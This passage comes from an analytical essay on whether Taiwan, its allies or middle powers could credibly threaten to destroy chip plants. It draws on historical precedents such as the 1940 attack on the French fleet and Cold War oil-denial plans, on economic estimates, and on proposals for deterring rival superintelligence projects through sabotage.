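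O'Brien compared the situation to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940, which killed more than 1,000 French sailors. Britain wanted to keep a defeated ally's ships out of German hands, and the new French government broke off relations with London over the attack. The comparison suggests that he was thinking of action after Taiwan had lost, without its consent. When German troops came to seize the remaining French fleet at Toulon in November 1942, French crews sank most of it. The British attack may therefore have been unnecessary, though Britain could not have known that in 1940.

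Less than two weeks after the Doha interview, O'Brien distanced himself from his remarks while in Taipei. He said that only China threatened Taiwan and that the chip industry "isn't going to survive a war with China", according to FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023). yam News counts three such clarifications. In them, O'Brien blamed China for any loss of the industry, but he did not clearly withdraw his claim that Washington would not let China have the plants.

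In February 2024, before Donald Trump nominated him as under secretary of defense for policy, Elbridge Colby wrote in a post that "disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes if China is taking over Taiwan", and that this would be the least of Taiwan's problems by then. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*, he also thought the decision should not be left to Taiwan's government or military. He was writing as a private citizen, so the post is evidence of his own view, not of American policy.

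Congressman Seth Moulton said in 2023 that other people had raised bombing the plants as a possible deterrent, but he did not endorse it. Press reports often present him as another advocate, which Harris disputed in 19FortyFive.

McKinney and Harris have always insisted that Taiwan must make the threat itself. McKinney writes that the United States was meant only to support Taiwan's leaders, not to act by itself. Harris called an American attack on the plants a shocking act against a close friend and "tantamount to a declaration of war" on China. In his view, threatening such an attack would insult Taiwan and commit the United States to a conflict that could become a third world war.

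### Why an ally might be easier to believe

The United States would lose much less than Taiwan if the plants were gone, so Beijing might find an American threat easier to believe. Suppose, using the earlier formula, that Washington values a full supply of Taiwanese chips at 30, expects to get 20 of that from an occupied Taiwan, and values keeping the plants out of China's hands at 50. If it is already fighting China, it might lose only 15 from further retaliation for bombing the plants. The United States would then be better off destroying the plants once the chance of Taiwan's defeat passed 30/45, or 67%, compared with 80% for Taiwan.

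If the United States had stayed out of the war, bombing the plants would bring it in, as Harris warned. With losses from retaliation set at 60, the United States would be better off leaving the plants alone even if Taiwan was certain to lose. An American threat is therefore most believable if Beijing already expects American forces to fight. If Beijing expects them to stay out, it has little reason to think they would start a war with a nuclear power over factories Taiwan had already lost.

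The lower threshold also creates a conflict between the allies. When the chance of defeat was between 67% and 80%, the United States would want to bomb plants that Taiwan still hoped to save. Taiwan could ask for a veto, but then the plants would survive until it was ready to give them up, and the threat would be no more credible than before. If Taiwan consented in advance without a veto, it would be delegating the decision to someone with different interests, as Schelling suggested. Taiwanese voters might find this arrangement harder to accept than a pledge by their own president.

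If Taiwan refused to let the United States destroy its plants, it might have to defend them against its ally. Chiu's reply to the reports about Moulton suggests that Taiwan's armed forces would try. American planners would also need to know where Taiwanese troops and workers were, and Taiwan's government might not tell them if it suspected why they were asking.

### The oil-denial plans

The United States and Britain faced the same problem of consent when they planned to destroy other countries' oil facilities during the Cold War. In August 1948 American military chiefs did not expect to hold the Middle East against a determined Soviet attack. The National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948) proposed that the oil companies form demolition teams of their American employees, acting on the secretary of state's orders. The paper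 acknowledged that the United States had no right under international law to destroy a friendly country's resources in peacetime without that country's consent, but it let the secretary of state decide whether to tell Saudi Arabia's king.

In January 1949, President Truman approved a revised version of the plan, the National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948), which allowed destruction only as a last resort. That spring, according to *Truman OK'd sabotage plot*, a State Department official took Parker Hart, the new consul general in Dhahran, to a quiet corner of a Washington club, told him about the plan and instructed him to tell nobody.

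Four years later the technical plans were well advanced, but the companies would not take responsibility for carrying them out. According to the National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953), the companies feared losing their concessions, the rights to extract oil granted by host governments, and believed that their employment contracts gave them no right to order staff to do such work. Officials decided instead to wait until war came and then ask employees to volunteer as individuals.

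The companies also wanted protection from blame and losses. American officials suggested that the governments hand over letters at the last moment, stating that the governments had requisitioned the property and that the employees were not acting for the company. Companies asked for an officer to be in their offices when the order came. They thought they would have a clearer legal claim to compensation if a field commander had ordered the destruction.

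The Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) withdrew furthest from the planning. In early 1952 it stopped most of its planning in Saudi Arabia because the U.S. government would not tell the Saudi government about it. In July it asked the Americans to remove the plans and explosives from its property. Officials left the explosives there because they could find no secure way to move them.

Neither Washington nor London wanted the host governments to know about the plans. Both were about to ask Middle Eastern states to help defend the region, and Britain had publicly promised to defend it. British officials thought Arab governments would not cooperate if they learned that the British were preparing for their countries to be overrun. But Aramco and the Kuwait Oil Company would not agree to destroy their property unless those governments consented. Secrecy therefore made the plans harder to carry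 out. It also meant the plans could do little to deter Moscow unless Soviet spies found out about them.

Britain was responsible for Iraq and Iran, and it relied more on soldiers and aircraft than on companies. It had reason to doubt that local authorities would cooperate. During the Second World War, British troops and oil company staff did some demolition work in Iraq but postponed the rest until the enemy was close. By then, Iraqi authorities had put guards on the installations and were watching the British staff, who could not finish the job. In Iran, Britain lost the expert staff it needed when the country nationalised its oil in 1951. That left only bombing, which would probably have killed many people at the Abadan refinery. Britain asked the United States to accept joint responsibility for the effects, and the United States replied that a formal agreement was unnecessary. The National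 Security Archive's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show* (2016) reported that British planners also considered nuclear weapons.

In December 1953 the planners admitted that the United States could no longer prepare the destruction in Saudi Arabia, because Aramco would not cooperate without Saudi consent, which nobody had obtained. The National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953) proposed asking the Saudis for consent and using American forces if war came before they gave it. The main purpose also changed to preserving the oil for the West to use later, because the planners now thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union could use it outside the region.

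According to IranWire, a 1957 policy gave even more weight to preserving the oil and relied on the American military to take "direct action" against the facilities. Company volunteers were no longer needed, but American forces would have had to reach the oilfields in time. Washington still did not tell the local governments about the plan.

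## What allies lose and how they respond

If Taiwan destroyed its chip plants, countries around the world would run short of chips. Friendly governments therefore have a reason to prevent an invasion and, once one has begun, to stop Taiwan from destroying the plants.

Beijing can take both reasons into account. Suppose it thinks Taiwan, left to itself, has a 60% chance of destroying the plants in time. That is enough to deter an attacker who would hold back at 50% or more. If Beijing also sees a 30% chance that allies would talk Taiwan out of it, the chance of losing the plants falls to 42%, which is too low to deter that attacker.

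### What a halt in chip output would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a war over Taiwan between the United States and China and estimated that world output would fall by 9.6% in the first year, or about US$10.6 trillion. South Korea would lose 23% of its output, Japan 14.7%, the European Union 10.9% and the United States 6.6%. Much of this loss is unrelated to the plants, because the scenario also includes an end to all trade between the United States and China, disruption to ports across East Asia, and a financial shock similar in scale to the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

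The same model's blockade scenario comes closer to showing the effect of losing only the plants' chips. World output falls by 5.3%, or about US$5.9 trillion, mostly because of the chip shortage. The scenario assumes that the blockade lasts a year and removes 62% of the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips (the kind that do the computing) and 31% of less advanced ones. It also assumes higher tariffs between China and the United States and its allies, so the chip shortage doesn't account for the whole loss.

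The difference between the two scenarios includes more than the cost of the fighting. The chip shortage is also worse in the war scenario, because China stops exporting its own chips and manufacturers elsewhere lose access to materials.

Other estimates vary widely. The table includes a confidential study that the consulting firm McKinsey wrote in 2022 for the American chip industry's trade association, as described in Mickle's New York Times article *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. It also includes Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* and a lower figure from Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

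| Estimate | What stops | Loss | Assumptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | Taiwan's trade, for a year | 5.3% of world output, 3.2% of American and 8.9% of Chinese | Factories cut output in line with their chip supply |
| McKinsey's study, as reported by Mickle | Taiwan's chip supply | 11% of American output and 16% of Chinese | Many large US firms have enough chips for several months |
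| Rhodium Group | Taiwan's trade | Over US$2 trillion of activity at risk, including up to US$1.6 trillion in revenue of chip-using firms | Measures activity at risk, not lost output; leaves out sanctions and fighting |
| Vision of Humanity | Taiwan's trade | 2.8% of world output, or US$2.7 trillion | China and Taiwan bear US$1.6 trillion of it |

The estimates for the United States differ by a factor of more than three, partly because nobody knows how well factories could cope without Taiwanese chips. A small shortage could do great damage, since a car missing one cheap chip may be unsaleable. Bloomberg Economics calculates that if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the world's loss in a war would exceed 15%. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, treats the shortage partly as a price increase and estimates that a major disruption would make logic chips 59% more expensive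 for American producers. Firms that could still buy chips at that price would have a serious problem but would not have to stop production completely.

McKinsey's study also had a political purpose. Biden administration officials had encouraged the industry to examine its dependence on Taiwan because they wanted more chips made in America, and a high estimate helped their case. The study's figures may still be right, but they are not a neutral check on the lower estimates.

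### What demolition would add

These estimates mostly cover the first year, when an invasion or blockade would probably stop production at the fabs anyway. Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to the fabs may be unavoidable in a war because many military targets are near them. Most of the first-year loss would therefore occur even if Taiwan never ordered the fabs destroyed.

Demolition matters more in later years. If the plants survived a blockade, recovery could begin when it ended, although idle plants might need months to resume exports, but if Taiwan had destroyed them, the world would have to wait for replacements. Suppose the world loses 5% of a year's output in the first year in either case, and surviving plants then recover fully. If demolition causes further losses of 4%, 3% and 2% in the next three years, it adds 9% of a year's output to the total loss. An estimate covering only the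 first year would include none of that addition.

Michèle Flournoy, a former US defence official, objected at a Milken Institute event in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. McKinney called this a strange argument, because an invasion would already have done enormous damage to Taiwan and the world economy, and might have started a third world war.

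McKinney is largely right about the first year, but Flournoy would have had a stronger case if she had talked about later years. McKinney argues that the threat deters because the loss would last. That is a good argument before a war, but once deterrence has failed, an ally deciding what to advise would face the lasting loss with no deterrent benefit.

The allies' loss also depends on what would happen to captured plants. If China kept the chips for itself, or if foreign suppliers refused to support the plants, the allies would lose the chips whether or not Taiwan destroyed the plants. Bloomberg Economics thinks Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the chip industry, even after a peaceful unification. Flournoy's objection is strongest if the allies would keep buying chips from an occupied Taiwan, though they might not want to admit in advance that they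 would.

### Pressure to keep the plants intact

In January 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that dependence on Taiwan was the biggest threat to the world economy. If China blockaded the island or its chipmaking capacity were destroyed, he said, "it would be an economic apocalypse". He said Taiwan made 97% of high-end chips, a figure Mickle says is slightly higher than the industry's estimates.

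A government that describes the loss in Bessent's terms seems unlikely to encourage Taiwan to cause it, even though some Americans have called for destroying the plants. Bessent was not talking about deliberate destruction by Taiwan, but Beijing could reasonably conclude from his remarks that Washington would try to restrain Taipei.

Washington would have plenty of leverage. Taiwan would need weapons, money and perhaps a refuge for its government. Let P be the harm Taiwan would suffer from losing some of this help if it destroyed the plants against its allies' wishes. With the symbols used earlier, destroying them is now the better choice when

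c > (V + P) / (V + D − R − v).

With the earlier example values, a P of 10 raises the threshold chance of defeat from 0.8 to 0.88. A P of 25 raises it to 1, so Taiwan would never do better by destroying the plants. Allies could therefore undo the threat by telling Taiwan privately that help might stop.

Allies could fail to get Taiwan to spare the plants if they found out too late, and they might not agree among themselves. Japan and South Korea have more to lose from a war than the United States, according to Bloomberg Economics' figures. This could make them press Taiwan harder to spare the plants, but it also gives them more reason to prevent an invasion. In 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that an attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. That legal phrase would allow Japan to use its armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *The chips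 chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. She did not single out chips, and Japan has other reasons to worry about a war so close to its territory.

### Building capacity elsewhere

Allies can reduce their losses by making more chips at home. The United States has tried this under two presidents, but Mickle reports that its largest technology companies responded slowly. In July 2023 the heads of American intelligence gave a classified briefing on Taiwan to the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The companies still placed no significant new orders for American-made chips, which cost over 25% more. Bill Wiseman, who helps lead McKinsey's chip practice, said executives reason that if a crisis ruins them, it will ruin their competitors too.

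President Trump's administration relied on tariffs. In January 2025 Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, told TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, that TSMC could either invest in Intel and run its factories or build more of its own in the United States. Wei chose to build, and TSMC promised another US$100 billion and four more American plants by 2028. In April the administration announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods other than chips. Lutnick then asked Taiwanese officials to get TSMC to invest even more. The officials objected that TSMC was a private company, but they asked it to help.

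Lutnick also proposed that the two countries each make half of the chips, which Taipei rejected, according to TRT World. A later deal gave Taiwanese chip companies relief from some tariffs if they planned to produce in the United States. TSMC agreed to buy land for at least five more plants in Arizona as part of a US$150 billion commitment by Taiwanese technology firms, and Taiwan's government added US$250 billion in credit guarantees. Taipei was therefore willing to help expand American production, but not to the 50% or 40% share Lutnick wanted.

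These plants will not end American dependence soon. The United States would make about 10% of the world's chips in 2030, roughly the same share as in 2020, because other countries are building too. The first Nvidia AI chip made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins it to other chips. If Taiwan lost its packaging plants as well as its fabs, some of Arizona's output would be of little use until packaging plants opened elsewhere.

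As American chipmaking capacity grows, Taiwan's threat to destroy its plants will give an ally less reason to intervene. In the earlier example, an ally valued Taiwan's freedom at 50 and a full supply of Taiwanese chips at 30. If Taiwan had credibly promised to destroy the plants just before losing them, intervening would be worth 80 to the ally, so it would intervene at a cost of 70. If new plants at home cut the value of Taiwanese chips to 15, intervening would be worth only 65, and the ally would stay out.

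The same ally would also have less reason to save the plants. In the example of American bombing, Washington valued a full supply of chips at 30 and the supply from an occupied Taiwan at 20, and it preferred to destroy the plants once the chance of Taiwan's defeat passed 67%. If both values halved, the threshold would fall to 15/40, or 38%. Building plants elsewhere would make allies less likely to rescue Taiwan and more willing to see its industry destroyed. Beijing might find the threat easier to believe, but Taiwan would be more likely to face the invasion alone.

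Goldstein worries about the opposite effect. He argues that TSMC's US investment, which he puts at $250 billion for ten plants, could give Americans a sizeable economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and may come to look like a "large bribe". He could be right while the Arizona plants depend on Taiwanese packaging and expertise, because each new plant then puts more American money at risk in a war. Once the plants can operate without Taiwan, the American stake in the island should shrink.

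### Compensation, and the Romanian oilfields in 1916

Allies that wanted Taiwan's threat to be credible could promise to pay it a sum M if it destroyed its plants and then survived the war. This would lower the threshold by as much as an equal penalty that Taiwan paid only if it kept the plants and held out. An M of 50 would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.67. An M of 100, the full value of the plants, would lower it to zero, because Taiwan would lose nothing by wrecking them as soon as the war began. The allies would then be paying for demolitions that were premature or mistaken. If Taiwan valued denial at only 30, even full payment would fail, as the penalty did.

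Rebuilding TSMC's plants in Taiwan would be enormously expensive. The company's market value, in the figures Shih Jun-ji used, was roughly US$1.1 trillion, more than twenty times the domestic chip subsidies the United States approved in 2022. Market value is a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding because it includes expected profits and plants abroad, but even a tenth of that amount would be hard to get through a legislature. Even with the funding, new EUV machines could not be obtained quickly.

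Romania received a promise of this kind during the First World War. It joined the Allies in August 1916, and by autumn German and Austro-Hungarian armies were advancing on its oilfields around Ploiești, north of Bucharest. Germany badly needed the oil, so Britain sent John Norton-Griffiths, an engineer and member of parliament, to destroy the wells, refineries and stocks before the Germans arrived.

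Romania's government was reluctant to destroy its main industry while its army might still hold the line. It consented in November, after the Allies had promised to pay for the damage. Norton-Griffiths often moved faster than local officials and managers wanted, and sometimes acted over their protests. His teams wrecked about 70 refineries and burned some 800,000 tons of oil. Bucharest fell on 6 December. The Germans needed about five months to restart production, and output in 1917 was about a third of its 1914 level.

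Disputes over payment lasted for years after the war. Foreign companies had owned many of the installations, and the wartime promise had not settled who would pay them. The American government demanded compensation from Britain for Romano-Americana, a subsidiary of Standard Oil. Britain denied liability and argued that the claim should go to Romania, and the United States eventually took it there. It is unclear how much the owners received in total.

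Romania might have agreed without the promise, since by late November it was about to lose the oilfields anyway. The case is better evidence of how allies behave afterwards. A government in Taipei that knew about the dispute, and TSMC's foreign shareholders, would want a treaty naming who would pay, how much and to whom. Allies might not want to sign one, because signing would publicly make them partners in the threat.

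### The French fleet, 1940–42

An ally that does not trust the defender to destroy the asset may destroy it first. Britain did this to the French fleet in July 1940, and Robert O'Brien later applied that precedent to Taiwan.

As France collapsed in June 1940, Admiral François Darlan, the head of its navy, assured Winston Churchill that the fleet would never fall into German hands. The armistice of 22 June then required most French warships to disarm under German or Italian control in ports that Germany and Italy would name. Germany declared it would not use the ships in the war. Darlan secretly ordered his captains to sink them if a foreign power tried to take them.

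Darlan appears to have meant what he said, but the British government had good reasons not to depend on his word. He now served in a government that had made peace with Germany and could overrule or replace him. The ships might be in port, partly disarmed, when German troops arrived. And Britain, which expected an invasion, might not survive if Germany added the French ships to its own and Italy's.

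On 3 July a British force reached Mers-el-Kébir, a naval base in French Algeria, and told Admiral Marcel-Bruno Gensoul he could join the British, sail to a British port, take his ships to the French Caribbean, or sink them within six hours. Under the first two options, Britain promised to return the ships after the war or pay for any damage. Gensoul refused to act under threat and repeated that the Germans would not get his ships. The British opened fire, destroying one battleship, disabling others and killing nearly 1,300 men. The battleship *Strasbourg* escaped to Toulon, in southern France.

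The attack dealt with only part of the fleet. Britain still had to rely on Darlan's promise for the ships at Toulon, and their officers now had much more reason to hate Britain. In November 1942 Darlan went over to the Allies after they landed in North Africa, and urged the Toulon fleet to leave port. Its commander, Admiral Jean de Laborde, refused. But when German troops broke into the base before dawn on 27 November, the crews scuttled more than 70 vessels, including three battleships that had survived the British attack.

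Less than two weeks later, a French admiral surrendered the port of Bizerte in Tunisia to the Germans, who took several small warships and submarines. Both commanders belonged to the same navy and had heard the same promise.

Britain's choice in 1940 depended on how sure it was that the French would keep their pledge to scuttle their fleet rather than let Germany take it. Suppose an ally would lose 100 if the attacker captured the asset and 20 if the ally destroyed it first. The ally will act first unless it thinks the defender's pledge is at least 80% likely to hold. It might therefore destroy the asset even if it believed the defender was sincere and would probably succeed. The scuttling at Toulon in 1942 shows that the French could carry out their pledge, but not that 80% would have been a reasonable estimate in July 1940. By the time of Toulon, they had had two more years to prepare,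 and Germany no longer looked certain to win.

Taiwan's pledge would have to satisfy two governments with different standards. A 60% chance of destruction might be enough to deter Beijing, but Washington might want 80% before leaving the destruction to Taipei. Taiwan could let American officers inspect its preparations, but neither the officers nor Beijing could tell from these whether the president would give the order. Britain offered the French ways to move their ships out of Germany's reach, which would have made France's promise to destroy them unnecessary. Taiwan cannot move its plants, but it could evacuate the engineers or give ASML the authority to disable the machines.

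### Trust at home

France's new government used Mers-el-Kébir in its propaganda against Britain. Beijing has similarly used the claim that Washington would destroy TSMC, even though no attack has occurred.

*China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (Robbins 2023) reports findings by Doublethink Lab, an independent Taiwanese research group. Starting in December 2021, a month after McKinney and Harris's article appeared, the group recorded about 2,900 items of "suspicious information" from Chinese actors or accounts. Many were about TSMC, including the claim that the United States would blow it up. Later messages accused Washington of "hollowing out" the company. After Bloomberg reported on the hypothetical plans to evacuate engineers, one message described a plane taking TSMC to America.

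McKinney complains that these messages almost always left out the condition that China would have to invade first. Without that condition, a warning to Beijing looks like an American plot against Taiwan. Congressman Seth Moulton likewise accused the Chinese Communist Party of taking his remarks out of context.

In February 2023 Chinese state media accounts began discussing a broader claim, that the United States had a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". According to Columbia Political Review's *The Irony behind the Rise of “America Skepticism” in Taiwan*, a report of the plan on Taiwanese television that month cited a "renowned journalist" in Washington who worked for Radio Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. David Sacks noted in his Council on Foreign Relations article that in March China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, publicly asked why the United States was secretly drawing up such a plan.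 Sacks thinks talk of destroying the plants helps Beijing persuade Taiwanese people that America sees them as a pawn, and makes them less willing to resist.

The campaign may also have an effect that Beijing does not want. The more often Chinese media repeat that the plants would not survive an invasion, the more Chinese readers, including officials, may come to expect it, which is close to what McKinney and Harris wanted China's leaders to believe.

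Distrust of the United States came partly from within Taiwan. The Taipei Times reported that the Information Operations Research Group (IORG), a Taiwanese civilian research organisation, had traced more than half of the narratives it studied to Taiwanese actors, and that Chinese actors were strongly inclined to spread them. IORG's *Defining US Skepticism* linked seven narratives to TSMC's American expansion in late 2022 and twelve to the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. The claim about destroying TSMC also had some basis in what Americans had said. Cheng (2026) noted in *How Taiwan Became the Chipmaker for the World* that Elbridge Colby's nomination to a senior Pentagon job made headlines in Taiwan because of his posts on the subject.

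*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* used about 140,000 messages that people sent to the fact-checking service Cofacts. Among the misinformation topics most closely tied to elections, attacks on relations with the United States were by far the largest, with 10,826 entries. About a quarter of the narratives about the United States concerned technology, though the study gives no figure for how many mentioned TSMC. More than half portrayed the United States as weak or declining. Because the data consist of messages people received and questioned, they don't measure what people believed.

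In surveys by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, the share of people who considered the United States trustworthy fell from 45.35% in 2021 to 33.9% in 2023 (Chung 2023, *Only 9.3% in Taiwan trust China*). One academic blamed the American response to the war in Ukraine. The campaign about TSMC may have contributed, but so may the withdrawal from Afghanistan and many other factors. Robbins likewise says the ruling party's poor results in the 2022 local elections may have had unrelated causes.

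No published poll appears to have asked Taiwanese people whether they would support destroying the chip plants. Duke University's *2025 Taiwan National Security Studies Survey* asked about independence, unification, American military help and what respondents would do in a war, but not about chips. Stanford FSI's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* reports that debates over TSMC's investments have become closely linked to how people see national defence.

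The nearest evidence is a poll reported by the Taipei Times in February 2025, in which 62.5% agreed that the chip industry was a "silicon shield" that would lead the United States and other Western countries to intervene if China attacked. In the same poll, 84.8% said they would oppose a demand by Trump that TSMC transfer its most advanced manufacturing technology to the United States. People who expect working plants to bring help have a strong reason to oppose destroying them while help might still come. Some might accept their destruction once Chinese troops were about to take the plants and no help was coming. Pollsters who asked only whether Taiwan should "destroy TSMC" would miss this difference.

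## Using the threat against a state ahead in AI

A middle power (a state with real economic or technical weight that does not lead in AI) could also use a self-destruction threat against a state that does. American companies build many of the most capable AI systems, but they depend on chips from Taiwan, lithography machines from the Netherlands and chemicals from Japan. If the United States cut one of these countries off from American AI, or used AI to coerce it, that country could threaten to destroy its fabs, its toolmaking plants or the data centres on its soil. The United States would then be the attacker and the middle power the defender, even if neither used military force.

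Fear of American dominance in AI might drive an ally of the United States to threaten to destroy its own key industries. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks American companies will probably be the first to develop superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. It thinks the United States might then produce 99% of the world's output. It advises the UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other democracies to secure lasting access to American AI while Washington still needs their help against China. It does not advise them to destroy their own industries, and a threat to do so would be even harder to believe than Taiwan's threat against an invader.

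### Plants the defender is not about to lose

During an invasion, Taiwan might expect to lose its plants anyway, so destroying them could add fairly little to its losses. A Dutch government that lost access to American AI would still have ASML, so it would give up the full value of the company's plants by destroying them.

In the earlier example, destroying the plants became the better choice once the chance of losing them passed 80%. If a dispute over AI carried only a 5% chance of losing them, keeping them would be worth 96 to the defender and destroying them 2.25. The defender would then destroy them only if the penalty for breaking its promise to do so exceeded 93.75, compared with 37.5 when the chance of loss was 50%.

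This calculation slightly understates the value of destroying the plants, because it counts the benefit of denial only if an occupier arrives. An AI leader already benefits from the plants by buying what they make, so destroying them would deny it that supply immediately. If the defender's benefit from denial is counted in full, less the harm from reprisals, destruction is worth 60 − 15, or 45, which is still less than half of 96. The defender would have to value denial at more than 111 to prefer destroying the plants.

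Reprisals could also do more harm, because the leader may be protecting the defender. Japan and South Korea rely on American forces, and Taiwan on American weapons. If losing that protection raised the harm from reprisals to 50, destruction would be worth only 10. Weakening the United States might also help China, which several of these governments fear more.

A government might feel differently if it believed that American AI would soon end its country's independence. If it put the chance of losing control of its plants at 90%, destroying them would be the better choice under the original formula, as it was for a Taiwan close to defeat. But a state that falls behind in AI need not become helpless. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring an attack. This might reassure Britain more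 than Japan, which has no nuclear weapons.

The harm may also be hard to see. The leader could release new models abroad six months late, charge foreigners more, refuse military customers, or keep its best systems for its own use without announcing them. These are salami tactics, and no government would wreck its largest company over a six-month delay. Forethought thinks access is already under threat, citing developments around Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic. A state that threatens to act if it loses access could also carry out the threat by mistake, since a company might suspend foreign customers for commercial or safety reasons without an order from the US government.

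### What American officials feared in the ASML talks

Chatham House, a think tank, says that ASML's position gives the Netherlands "a geopolitical bargaining chip". In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested whether it gave the Dutch influence in practice by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials about their governments' negotiations between 2022 and 2024. Dylan chose ASML because it was the company most likely to give a middle power influence over the United States, so if it did not, companies in weaker positions probably would not either.

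In the negotiations, Washington wanted the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales to China of deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, an older type of lithography tool. Dylan sorted the interview answers into categories to see whether the Dutch would have acted when they did without American pressure, and why Washington had not pushed harder. The published findings are a preview of a longer paper and do not include the number of interviews.

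The Dutch seem to have had less influence than ASML's sales to China suggest. In October 2022 Washington restricted its own toolmakers, which a senior official called a "down payment" on what it would ask of others. The Dutch introduced controls in June 2023 but still let ASML ship many machines to China, whose share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. However, Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The Dutch revoked some of the licences after the Americans discovered how much ASML was shipping.

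Throughout the talks, Washington could have used its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. One former official described the rule as a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked why Washington had waited, officials mainly said that President Biden wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them. Some worried that foreign firms would redesign their products without American parts. No former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason to delay, and several thought in hindsight that they should have acted sooner.

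Dylan attributes this to ASML's heavy dependence on the United States. ASML makes EUV machines under an American licence, and its subsidiary in San Diego supplies their light source. If the Dutch had stopped deliveries, they would have badly damaged ASML, and Washington could have retaliated through finance or security as well as technology. One interviewee thought the Dutch had never been willing to run the risks of using ASML as a weapon.

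The Dutch never threatened to retaliate, so the interviews cannot show how Washington would have responded to an explicit threat. The stakes for the Netherlands were also fairly low, since Washington was asking it to give up some sales. A country cut off from advanced AI might be much angrier. Former officials may also dislike admitting that a small ally worried them. The study is still useful evidence that a state ahead in AI may not fear a threat that would hurt the country making it, even when that country controls something the leading state badly needs. The Americans apparently did not expect the Dutch even to stop deliveries, which would have hurt the Netherlands much less than destroying ASML's factories.

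Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls an asset that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. The leading power would lose more than the middle power if it lost access to the asset.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for long enough to matter.

The second condition is stricter than necessary. A leader will back down if its expected loss is greater than what it would gain by coercion, even if the middle power would lose more. But a middle power with more to lose is less likely to carry out its threat, so the condition is a reasonable guide to whether the leader will believe the threat. Destroying the asset makes the second and third conditions harder to meet, because the middle power loses its industry for good and then has less money to withstand retaliation.

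A middle power could instead withhold exports of tools and materials, or threaten to sell to China. Forethought favours threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses to share its AI, though it admits that this is far outside current political debate. The middle power would keep its plants and some of its income, while the United States would see supplies go to its main rival. Chatham House suggests a friendlier bargain, in which a country offers an AI company its specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Destroying the plants has one advantage over an embargo, because the United States could not then pressure the middle power into resuming sales, but this matters only if the middle power expects to give in to such pressure.

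### Threatening the leader's AI projects instead

A state could threaten the leader's AI projects instead of its own industry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called a system of such threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that no major power would let a rival develop superintelligence alone, because the rival could then dominate it. The threatened power would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert operations or cyberattacks and bombing data centres or otherwise attacking them with conventional weapons only as a last resort. They thought that states could deter rivals by making clear what they would attack and why.

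Under MAIM, a state that carries out its threat does not lose its own plants. V and v therefore drop out of the defender's formula, and the state only has to value denial more than it fears retaliation, though that retaliation could be a war with a nuclear power.

Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues objected that even a believable threat might not work. The leading state would have to stop its AI programme if it gave in, and would at worst lose the programme to sabotage if it carried on. Since the loss is about the same either way, it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

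Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM could be useful even against a leading state determined to build superintelligence. Rivals could threaten only projects that use especially dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors with little human involvement, which would give the leading state a reason to choose safer methods. That state would also have to spend money protecting its projects, and its response to minor sabotage would help rivals judge its intentions.

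The point about dangerous methods is the strongest part of the reply, because it means the leader would still keep something if it complied. The extra spending and the warning might slow a determined leader, but they would not deter it. A middle power that wanted only continued access to AI would be in a better position here, since the leader could comply and keep its whole programme.

Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. These are personal estimates, and Delaney treats them as largely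 independent, although China would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to fight back.

An American ally would probably have worse odds than China, because it has weaker armed forces and would be attacking the country that protects it. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, does not cover cases in which a third country does the deterring.

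### How long losing compute would delay the leader

A researcher mentored by Oscar Delaney has published a model of how far destroying compute would set back American and Chinese AI. The model is about enemy attacks, but it also helps estimate what a middle power could achieve by destroying its own plants.

In the model, a country can build superintelligence once its effective compute reaches a set level. Effective compute rises with better algorithms as well as more chips, so an algorithm that needs half as many calculations doubles it. The researcher takes the growth in the number and quality of chips from an existing forecast and estimates each country's share from data on large computing clusters. Software progress comes from another forecasting model, in which more compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The researcher then removes some of a country's chips and calculates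 how much later it reaches that level.

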